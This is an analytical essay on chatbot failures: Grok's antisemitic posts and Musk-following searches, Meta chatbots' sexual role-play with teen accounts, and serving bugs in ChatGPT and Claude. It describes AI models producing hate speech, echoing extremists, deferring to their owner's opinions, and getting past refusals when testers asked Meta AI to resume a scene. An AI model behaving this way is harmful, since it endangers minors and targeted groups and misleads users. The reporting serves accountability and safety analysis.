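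The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok said that a screenshot of an apparently unrelated video showed the account's owner, then commented on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and in a later reply it wrote approvingly of camps. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

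xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt that day. By late afternoon the bot had stopped answering in text. For a while it replied only with images, and then it stopped replying at all. Users could still talk to Grok in its private tab, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

### Musk's explanation and xAI's

xAI's statement on Tuesday evening gave no cause. It promised a filter for hate speech and mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Neither statement called the posts rare, so the edge-case label doesn't fit them. Musk's remark made users the main cause.

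Musk had a point, since some users were plainly trying to provoke the bot. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong", because developers find it hard to protect a model against every such attempt. But he did not think that manipulation explained all of the pro-Nazi posts, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*

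xAI published its apology late on Friday, 11 July, in California, which was already 12 July on the East Coast. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) set out, the company described this sequence:

1. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated a code path "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the language model and helps to prepare its input.
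2. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had marked as out of date.
3. These instructions told the model to reflect the "tone, context and language" of a post, to reply "just like a human" and be engaging, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".
4. In threads that contained extremist posts, the model followed the posts' lead when it should have answered responsibly or refused.
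5. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

The times are consistent, since sixteen hours after 11 PM Pacific is 3 PM on Tuesday (6 PM Eastern), about when users saw the text replies stop.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* noted that xAI's explanation echoed Musk's. Both involve users' posts, but they differ on where the fault lay. If users had simply outwitted the bot, the remedy would be to make it harder to trick. In xAI's account, the company's own software gave the bot instructions to match whoever was speaking, so it could echo hateful posts even if nobody was trying to trick it. X already had many trolls on Monday, so on this account the overnight change was in the bot. The old instructions were therefore a systematic cause, although the worst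 output appeared only in certain threads.

xAI also called the episode an isolated incident, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But this was the third time in five months that xAI had traced a public embarrassment to text in Grok's prompt.

### How matching the tone could lead to praise for Hitler

Suppose a user posts an insulting remark about a family with a Jewish surname, and a second user asks Grok whether it is true. Ordinary instructions would have Grok check the claim. The old instructions also have it match the remark's tone, which a calm correction would not do, so Grok writes something slightly snide. When a third user asks Grok what it means, the thread contains two hostile posts for it to match, including its own.

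xAI described an effect of this kind when it wrote that the lines had caused Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. Zvi Mowshowitz had suggested a related mechanism before xAI's apology, in *No, Grok, No*. Once a model's own output resembles an extremist's, it tends to predict what such a person would write next. Byrne Hobart, in a comment that Mowshowitz collected, wondered how often the training data contains a sentence saying that an author's surname makes no difference. People who think a surname is irrelevant rarely write about it, so antisemites may have written much of the text that discusses Jewish surnames in this way.

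The echo explanation also fits Grok's inconsistency. CBS News reported that Grok several times acknowledged having misidentified "Cindy Steinberg" and then made more antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok was echoing the latest post, it would apologize when replying to a critic and resume the abuse when replying to a troll. A fixed ideology should have produced more consistent replies.

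This explanation fits some posts less well. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, and the historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that people had merely manipulated Grok into posting offensive content. The instruction not to fear offending people might account for some unprompted remarks, but matching a thread's tone can't explain hate speech in a thread that had none. Mowshowitz pointed out that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so readers can't tell from screenshots how many of these posts were actually unprompted.

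The Hollywood answer apparently came before the code change. A user who saw the related answer about Democrats commented that the published prompts had not changed, which suggests the exchange took place before Sunday evening. If so, neither the public line nor the old instructions caused it. The user's leading question may be enough to explain the answer, which was far milder than Tuesday's posts, but Grok was already giving replies of this kind at least a day before the update that xAI blamed.

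### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI wrote that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a copy of its statement on the Dutch-language site *Groks instructies*. In a narrow sense this means that the update changed the model's input and left its weights alone. The private tab offers some support. Mowshowitz wrote on 9 July that, by all reports, only the public Grok had gone wrong. If both versions ran on the same model, the difference must have come from something only the public one had, such as its instructions or the threads it read.

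The X bot and the private tab may not have run on the same model. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models as a hobby, suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 behind the X bot before announcing it on 9 July. Read explains the reasoning in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* Early in the episode, the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 soon proved unusually focused on Musk's opinions. This is weak evidence, but the possibility that the models differed makes the private tab an imperfect comparison.

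The claim is hard to defend if it means that the model played no part in the failure. The old lines did not mention Jews or Hitler, so that material had to come from the model's training. xAI itself said the lines steered Grok to "ignore its core values" in order to be engaging, but post-training is supposed to make a model's values hold up against such ordinary instructions. If a system prompt was all that had kept Grok in check, Messing said, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a developer should prevent hate speech through post-training or with a separate detection model.

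Suppose researchers gave 1,000 hostile threads to Grok and a rival model, testing each model with and without the old instructions. Suppose also that Grok praised Hitler in 40 threads with the instructions and one without, while the rival did so in one with and none without. The instructions would be the trigger, since removing them would have cut Grok's failures by almost 98%. Grok's training would also be a cause, because the same instructions would have had almost no effect on the rival. Both findings would be compatible with xAI's narrow claim that it had changed only the input.

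CNN ran the closest published test on Grok 4 after the incident. Its correspondent told the model to adopt a white nationalist tone and asked whether people should be careful around Jews. Grok 4 answered yes and repeated several conspiracy theories, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. CNN repeated the test several times over several days, and by Sunday Grok 4 had stopped responding this way. The model's compliance with a user's request for a hateful tone supports Musk's complaint about compliance and suggests that the weakness was partly in the model. The test doesn't establish what happened on 8 July, because the model may have been different and CNN's request was far more explicit than xAI's old instructions.

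### The public prompt line, retrieved posts and training

Many people first blamed the line about "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI strengthened that view by deleting it. Experts disagreed about whether one sentence could have such a large effect. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond. Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the same line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, although those models had different training.

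The timing suggests that the line in Grok's public prompt allowing politically incorrect answers was not the main cause. xAI added it 31 hours before the faulty update, so if the line alone had been enough, the praise for Hitler should have started on Sunday night or Monday. Grok 4's prompt had a similar line when the model launched, a day after xAI deleted the original from Grok 3's. The Decoder reported that on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The report mentions no second outbreak, but by then xAI had promised a filter that could have hidden one.

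A New York Times test that put 41 political questions to Grok is more direct evidence about the public prompts. In May, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that between May and 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, but about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The public prompts could therefore change the political slant of Grok's answers, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. The test did not include the old instructions or any hostile threads, so it did not reproduce the behaviour of 8 July.

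Informed Comment (2025) describes a closer reproduction of the May failure. Researchers put text before their prompts telling Grok to treat claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite "Kill the Boer", and Grok then repeated the same propaganda in answers about baseball and HBO. The July prompt lines, by contrast, did not explicitly call for hate speech. Reproducing the July posts would require the old instructions, the model that was running that day, and the code that selected the posts it read. The instructions are now available, and *MechaHitler*, a video essay by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists them among its sources.

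Those posts could have contributed independently. Walls noticed that xAI had recently made a much larger change to the prompt, removing warnings to be cautious with X posts and web search results. Several users thought Grok was getting its information about "Steinberg" from far-right troll accounts. Relying on such posts would explain its factual errors, and the old instructions would explain why it adopted the tone. Poor sources alone don't explain the praise of Hitler well, because a model can repeat a false story about a stranger without recommending genocide.

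Outsiders most often suspected training. The American Prospect (2025) reported that the experts agreed Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, changing its system prompt, or both, to make it more right-wing. Messing also thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the public prompt line, but he said so before xAI had disclosed the old instructions. The suspicion about training was reasonable because Musk had asked for training material in June.

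Mowshowitz discussed emergent misalignment, one way such training could go wrong. Researchers had found that a model trained to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, could start giving them in unrelated areas too. The training apparently teaches the model to behave like a malicious character generally. If xAI had trained Grok on false and spiteful "facts", the model might have learned to act like the sort of person who posts them. Nobody outside the company could check whether xAI had trained Grok this way.

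Training doesn't explain well why the posts started and stopped so suddenly, unless xAI had also switched models. It could explain why Grok was easy to push into offensive posts. If earlier training had made the model more willing to offend, it might still have behaved tolerably until it was given the old instructions to match the tone of the posts around it. This combination of training and instructions is the best guess if the Hollywood answer came first, but the evidence for training's role is circumstantial.

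### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon found two faults in it that the company acknowledged within days. They differ from the posts on X, but they show how readily the new model took its views and even its identity from text it found online.

When someone asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison and several others reproduced this, and the model's reasoning log showed the searches. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a question starting "Who do you support" led to a search for Musk's views, while "Who should one support" produced a longer answer comparing the arguments. A question about the best type of mango led to no such search. AFP also found that Grok consulted Musk's posts only for certain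 questions. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it checked polls, then Musk's posts, and noted that his recent ones did not mention the race.

The published prompt did not instruct Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. Willison guessed that the model used Musk's opinions as a guide because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that when users asked the model what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

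The other fault appeared when users asked Grok 4, "What is your surname?" It has none, so it searched the internet, found the viral meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". Google had a similar problem in 2024, when news reports about its glue advice became a source for the same advice.

xAI changed the prompt to correct both faults. New lines told Grok to reason independently of the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. But a developer's note that xAI had added to the prompt by 13 July also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". With that note, the company acknowledged that part of the trouble with Musk's opinions lay in the model and that new instructions were only a stopgap.

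The admission concerns Grok 4 and doesn't disprove what xAI wrote about the X bot a day or so earlier. But if Walls was right that the bot already ran on Grok 4, the two failures would be much more closely connected, because the same model would have copied extremists' tone when told to match a thread and searched for someone else's opinion when asked for its own.

### Questions for xAI

Foreign governments reacted before xAI published its explanation. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission, according to Reuters reporting cited by NPR.

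On 21 July, 14 US senators and two members of the House, from both parties, wrote to Musk describing a "pattern of antisemitism" and said Grok had repeated a single antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked for written answers by 11 August on how xAI tests updates for antisemitism, whether its staff had seen warning signs before release, and which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

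The lawmakers' questions about July concerned the update Musk announced on the 4th, not the code change of 7 July, which xAI had publicly blamed nine days before they wrote. xAI could therefore have answered accurately about its tests before 4 July without explaining how retired instructions got back into the bot three days later. In its apology, xAI said it follows a standard procedure before releasing changes to the bot. Either that procedure didn't cover this kind of code, or it didn't include enough hostile threads to reveal the problem.

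xAI says it found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", as Willison (2025) quoted. An ablation is a removal test. With three suspect lines, a complete test would try all eight combinations on the same threads, because two lines may do harm together that neither does alone. The apology named the lines but gave no failure rates, so readers had to take the company's word for how much each one mattered. The line about not being afraid to offend people was also the one that Willison found missing from the published prompts. Its absence is consistent with an accident in code that xAI had not published, but it left outsiders unable to confirm when the company had written the line, when it had retired it, or whether the bot had used it before 7 July.

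## Meta's chatbots and underage users, April to August 2025

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta dismissed the reported use as "hypothetical". Less than four months later, Reuters revealed that Meta's written rules had permitted romantic conversations with children. A written policy is easier to read than a reward signal or a hidden prompt, but it is harder to show that it caused a particular answer.

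### The Journal's tests

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations over several months. The reporters began testing in January, after learning that Meta's staff had raised concerns. They tried Meta AI, the assistant built into the company's apps, and characters that users had created with Meta's tools. They posed as users of different ages, and some of their Instagram accounts were registered to 13-year-olds.

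Both Meta AI and the user-created characters engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Some characters presented themselves as minors to adult users. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Stating an age and school grade at the start did not prevent the role-play.

The Journal published no failure rate for the underage accounts. Its tests show that a teenager could have had such a conversation, but not how many teenagers did. The Journal compared its method to red-teaming, and its results matched what Meta's staff had found. One employee had written in an internal note that "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even when the user claimed to be 13.

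### "Not just fringe, it's hypothetical"

A Meta spokesman told the Journal that the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He added that Meta had taken measures against people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Meta was dismissing the problem as an edge case, as Google had with "uncommon queries", and also blaming the people who had asked the questions.

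Meta had a point about the method, because reporters who spend months looking for a failure will see it more often than ordinary users do. But the employee's note is hard to reconcile with Meta's reference to "hours".

Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. That rate, one response in 5,000, supports the claim that such answers were rare. It also undermines the word "hypothetical", because it means some accounts registered to minors were receiving sexual content, unless nearly all of those were test accounts.

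The percentage is a share of responses, not of teenagers. If two million teenagers each received 50 responses in a month, 20,000 of those 100 million responses would be sexual. They could have gone to 20,000 teenagers who got one each, or to 1,000 who got 20 each in long conversations. The figure also doesn't show the most relevant rate, which is how often the chatbot went along when a teenager tried to start a romantic scene.

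Meta later paid for similar tests of its competitors. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which summarizes reporting by Wired, describes hundreds of contractors who posed as minors and sent rival chatbots prompts on sensitive subjects, including more than 45,000 in one round in August 2025. Such testing is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but Meta had criticized the Journal for doing much the same thing.

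Officials did not accept that the failure was marginal. Three days after the Journal's report, a U.S. Senate letter (2025) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the failure "not merely an innocent oversight". The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published a letter to Meta, dated 27 May, that cited the Journal and noted that nearly a billion people used Meta AI every month. With so many users, even a very low failure rate can affect many people.

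### The standards document

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" in a story republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The document was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

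These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but forbade it to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write false stories about a living person if it added a disclaimer, and to write a paragraph arguing that one race was less intelligent than another.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed". Meta removed them that month, after Reuters asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out. The company declined to provide the updated document.

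### How written standards shape a chatbot

Such a document influences a language model indirectly, because trainers and reviewers use it to judge which answers are acceptable. Willison (2025), in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, called these documents some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave and regretted that companies keep them confidential.

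Suppose a contractor is scoring two draft replies to a 14-year-old who has started to flirt with the chatbot. One changes the subject, and the other plays along. The contractor gives the first 0.6 for engagement and the second 0.8, then subtracts 1 from any reply the standards call unacceptable. If the standards forbid playing along, the totals are 0.6 and −0.2, so training favours changing the subject. If they permit it, there is no penalty, the totals stay at 0.6 and 0.8, and training favours playing along.

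The same standards can also keep the company's checks from catching the behaviour. A filter built to enforce them would let a permitted reply through, and testers would not count it as a violation.

The Journal's sources described strong pressure to make the chatbots engaging. At the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, contestants competed to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and Meta loosened its rules. Among other changes, it exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

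### What the document proves

The document shows that Meta's written rules permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, but not how often such conversations took place or whether the rules caused any particular reply in the Journal's tests.

Some of those replies were sexually explicit, which goes beyond "romantic or sensual". The exception for role-play would explain them better, but the only public evidence for it is from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. The employee also complained in the note that the chatbot broke its rules, which suggests that enforcement was poor as well as the rules being permissive. The language model may have contributed too, since a model trained to continue a story tends to continue a romantic one.

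Meta changed the chatbots in April and removed the passages from the standards in August, but it published no failure rates from before and after either step, so its fixes do not show how much each cause contributed. In April, after hearing from the Journal, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers. This version refused to go beyond kissing but still allowed some romance, roughly as the standards did. This suggests that Meta was applying the standards' limit in practice, although the match could be a coincidence.

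### Whether the passages were a mistake

Stone may be right that the passages were errors. Lawyers and engineers can approve a 200-page document without weighing every example, and Stone said Meta's policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors.

But the passages look deliberate. They set a limit for children under 13, so somebody had considered what to allow. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Markey pointed out that the document repeatedly gave examples involving children, although Meta supposedly bars children from its platforms. He called the passage's inclusion "inexplicable".

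Internal messages that became public in January 2026 suggest that the rules reflected a deliberate choice. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained them for a lawsuit against Meta. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes several:

- In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed with him.
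- In February, an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that the chatbots should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters.
- In March, two employees wrote that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. They also wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

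In a further email, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

The February and March messages describe a policy that allowed teenagers romance but restricted explicit content, at least for the younger ones. The passages in the standards fit that policy fairly well. The evidence is limited because the state selected the messages, and Zuckerberg wrote none of those the report describes, so his views come second-hand. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and argued that even these messages showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users.

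The document's history would be better evidence. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) demanded every draft and version by 19 September 2025. A passage that appeared in only one version would support Stone's explanation, while one that survived several rounds of review would be much less likely to be a mistake.

### What the New Mexico courts decided

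New Mexico won its case, but the judgment is mainly about social media. The state sued in December 2023, before Meta released the companion chatbots, alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed young users. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment.

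The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) deals with chatbots in only one of its 79 numbered findings of fact. That finding cites testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualized interactions and about the dangers to minors. His testimony supports the Journal's finding that such conversations were possible, but it does not establish that the standards caused them. The jury's verdict concerned what Meta had told the public about the risks of its platforms.

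Evidence at the trial also included a much higher failure rate than Meta's 0.02%. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The two figures do not conflict, because Meta's covers all responses to minors, most of which presumably had nothing to do with sex, while safety tests use prompts meant to provoke a failure. The 67% was also the worst test result rather than the average.

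The 67% may not describe any chatbot that teenagers could use. A few days after McCoy testified, Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If Axios was reporting on the same tests, Meta's testing found serious weaknesses before a launch, which is the purpose of such testing.

### Changes for teenagers

Meta tightened its restrictions considerably over the following year. The version of Meta AI it introduced in April 2025 relied on the age users gave at registration, so it could not protect teenagers who had registered as adults. In tests shortly before the Journal published its report, Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play with a user who claimed to be underage. Instagram later blocked accounts registered to minors from AI Studio, where users create and find characters. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing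 Chatbot Platform AI Studio* confirmed the block with several test accounts.

After the Reuters report, Meta changed its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it developed a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) noted that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. In April, Meta announced that parents would be able to see what their children discussed with its AI, two years after employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

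The August judgment would make some of these limits mandatory. According to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, it orders Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a child. The decree lasts five years, but PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta has no deadline for introducing the safeguards and plans to appeal.

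## Faults in serving software: ChatGPT in February 2024, Claude in August and September 2025

Meta's standards and the old instructions in Grok's prompt both concerned what a chatbot should say. A chatbot can also fail because of a fault in the serving software that runs the model, even when its rules, training and prompt are in order. ChatGPT had such a fault for several hours in February 2024, and Claude had three in August and September 2025. OpenAI explained its fault within about a day, but Anthropic took more than a month, partly because many of Claude's answers were only somewhat worse than usual.

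### ChatGPT's gibberish

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes users who asked how to make a sun-dried tomato or wanted a fun fact about a basketball team. One user got a jazz recommendation followed by "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) quotes an answer to "What is a computer?" that mentioned "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science".

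OpenAI did not call the ChatGPT failure an edge case. At 6:40 PM Eastern it posted that it was investigating "unexpected responses", and seven minutes later it said it had identified the issue. It did not give Popular Science a cause but published one on its status page on Wednesday.

A language model handles tokens as numbers. OpenAI wrote that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step that chooses these numbers, so the model picked "slightly wrong" ones. Neighbouring numbers need not stand for related words. If "tomato" were number 4,210 and "treaty" were number 4,211, an error of one could replace "tomato" with "treaty" in a recipe. The model then continues from the wrong word, which makes further nonsense more likely. This fits one user's complaint that answers started well and then became incoherent.

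OpenAI also explained, in more technical terms, that inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, produced incorrect results on some hardware. These errors could have distorted the probabilities before the draw or corrupted the number drawn. OpenAI did not specify which had happened, describe the optimization, or say how many answers the bug had affected. The explanation is still credible, because the gibberish was unmistakable and OpenAI reported that it stopped after the fix.

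### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic first disclosed a problem in late August 2025, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for two and a half days. It blamed "a rollout of our inference stack", the software that runs the model, and said it had found the same fault in Opus 4. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

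On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two more bugs, one dating back to 5 August. The post-mortem of 17 September covered all three.

| What went wrong | Start | Models | End or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
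| The likeliest token dropped out | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The routing bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first, the bug misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it shares traffic among servers, and the misdirected share grew. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August.

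About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992^45).

Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages, and the software misdirects 16% of the messages. If it routes each message independently, nearly everyone gets a few bad answers. If it always sticks with the first server, 160 people have all 20 messages misdirected and the other 840 have none. The overall rate is the same, but in the second case most users will truthfully report no problems.

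The share of misdirected requests also varied with where customers bought access to Claude. It never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault came from misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

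The bug that dropped the most probable token dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes lost that token when it was supposed to choose it every time. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit format. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4120 and 0.4115 are equal when rounded to that 16-bit format but not in the 32-bit one, so different steps could rank them differently.

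In August 2025, Anthropic fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Any inaccuracy from the shortcut was supposed to be limited to the least likely candidates, but under some conditions it returned completely wrong results.

When the software loses the top candidate, it can produce a fluent, confident and wrong answer rather than gibberish. In the library chatbot's answer about Friday's talk, "free" had a probability of 0.70, "full" 0.25 and "cancelled" 0.045. Without "free", the software would pick "full" about 85% of the time. This error is much harder to recognize as a software fault than a stray Thai word.

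### Why the complaints looked like noise

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Once all three bugs were active, they produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with a load-balancing change that seemed routine.

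Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and a bug makes half the answers it affects wrong. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, the score drops by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone can move it by a point or more. At the peak of 16% of requests, the score would drop by more than six points, but only if the test questions ran on the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic also said that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final result may be correct despite a bad token early in a task. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

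Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. Even when they had an example, they had trouble catching the compiler bug because it could disappear when they turned on debugging tools.

The evidence for these causes is unusually good. Anthropic published the dates, the models affected and, for the routing bug, the rates. For the compiler bug, it wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which is close to a removal test. But it did not publish how much worse the answers from the wrong servers were, or how many answers the other two bugs degraded, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decline each bug caused.

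Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in the post-mortem contradicts this. But the routing bug spread because Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, so server management did unintentionally affect quality.

### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Half a year later, programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. This time the serving software was sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributed the decline to three changes in the product built around the model:

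- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how much the model works through a problem before acting, from high to medium. Long pauses had made the tool look frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".
- On 26 March, it released code meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code clear it again on every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
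- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on 20 April.

The memory bug kept deleting Claude's reasoning after a user returned from a break. If a programmer worked with Claude for ten turns, went to lunch and continued for ten more, the code should have discarded the reasoning from before lunch and kept everything after it. Instead, at turn 18 the model had access to the edits it had made since lunch but only its latest reasoning. As it continued working, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic thinks the same bug made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the copies it had stored to save computation.

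Programmers routinely leave a session for an hour, though Anthropic called an idle session a "corner case". The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

Anthropic's first detailed response had been much narrower. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had analysed her logs and found that Claude now tended to edit files without reading enough of them first. On 6 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thanked her but suggested that she had been misled by a display change that hid the model's reasoning without reducing it. He acknowledged the medium default, called it a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise it. Anthropic abandoned that default the next day. Cherny did not mention the memory bug, which was still active when he replied.

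Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. That is a little harsh on Cherny's reply, which disclosed two changes and did not call the complaints rare. But the reply left users to fix the problem by adjusting their settings.

The post-mortem probably doesn't explain every complaint. The earliest change it describes was made on 4 March, but Laurenzo's analysis dated a large drop in reasoning to late February. Cherny had pointed to "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason. In a later reply to a dissatisfied user, he wrote that the user's sessions had run on high effort throughout, and that Claude had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting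 too little reasoning. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the three causes.

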